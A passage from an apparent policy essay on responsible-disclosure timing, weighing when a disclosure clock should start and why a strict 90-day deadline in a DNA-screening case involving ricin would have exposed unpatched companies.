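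If the clock starts only when a company confirms a problem, the company can avoid starting it by not confirming anything. Staff who know that an investigation leads to a public report may find reasons not to investigate. Starting the clock when someone first raises the concern would make this harder, but it would also mean publishing some outlines of concerns that turn out to be unfounded.

A fixed date can also come too early. A strict 90-day deadline in the DNA case would have fallen on 25 January 2024, when the team had a patch that worked on ricin but was about six months from telling the wider industry. Publishing everything that day would have shown attackers how to get past companies that hadn't heard of the problem. Publishing only an outline might have been safe by then, but a skilled reader would have learned roughly what to try from even a careful one, and the tools were free.
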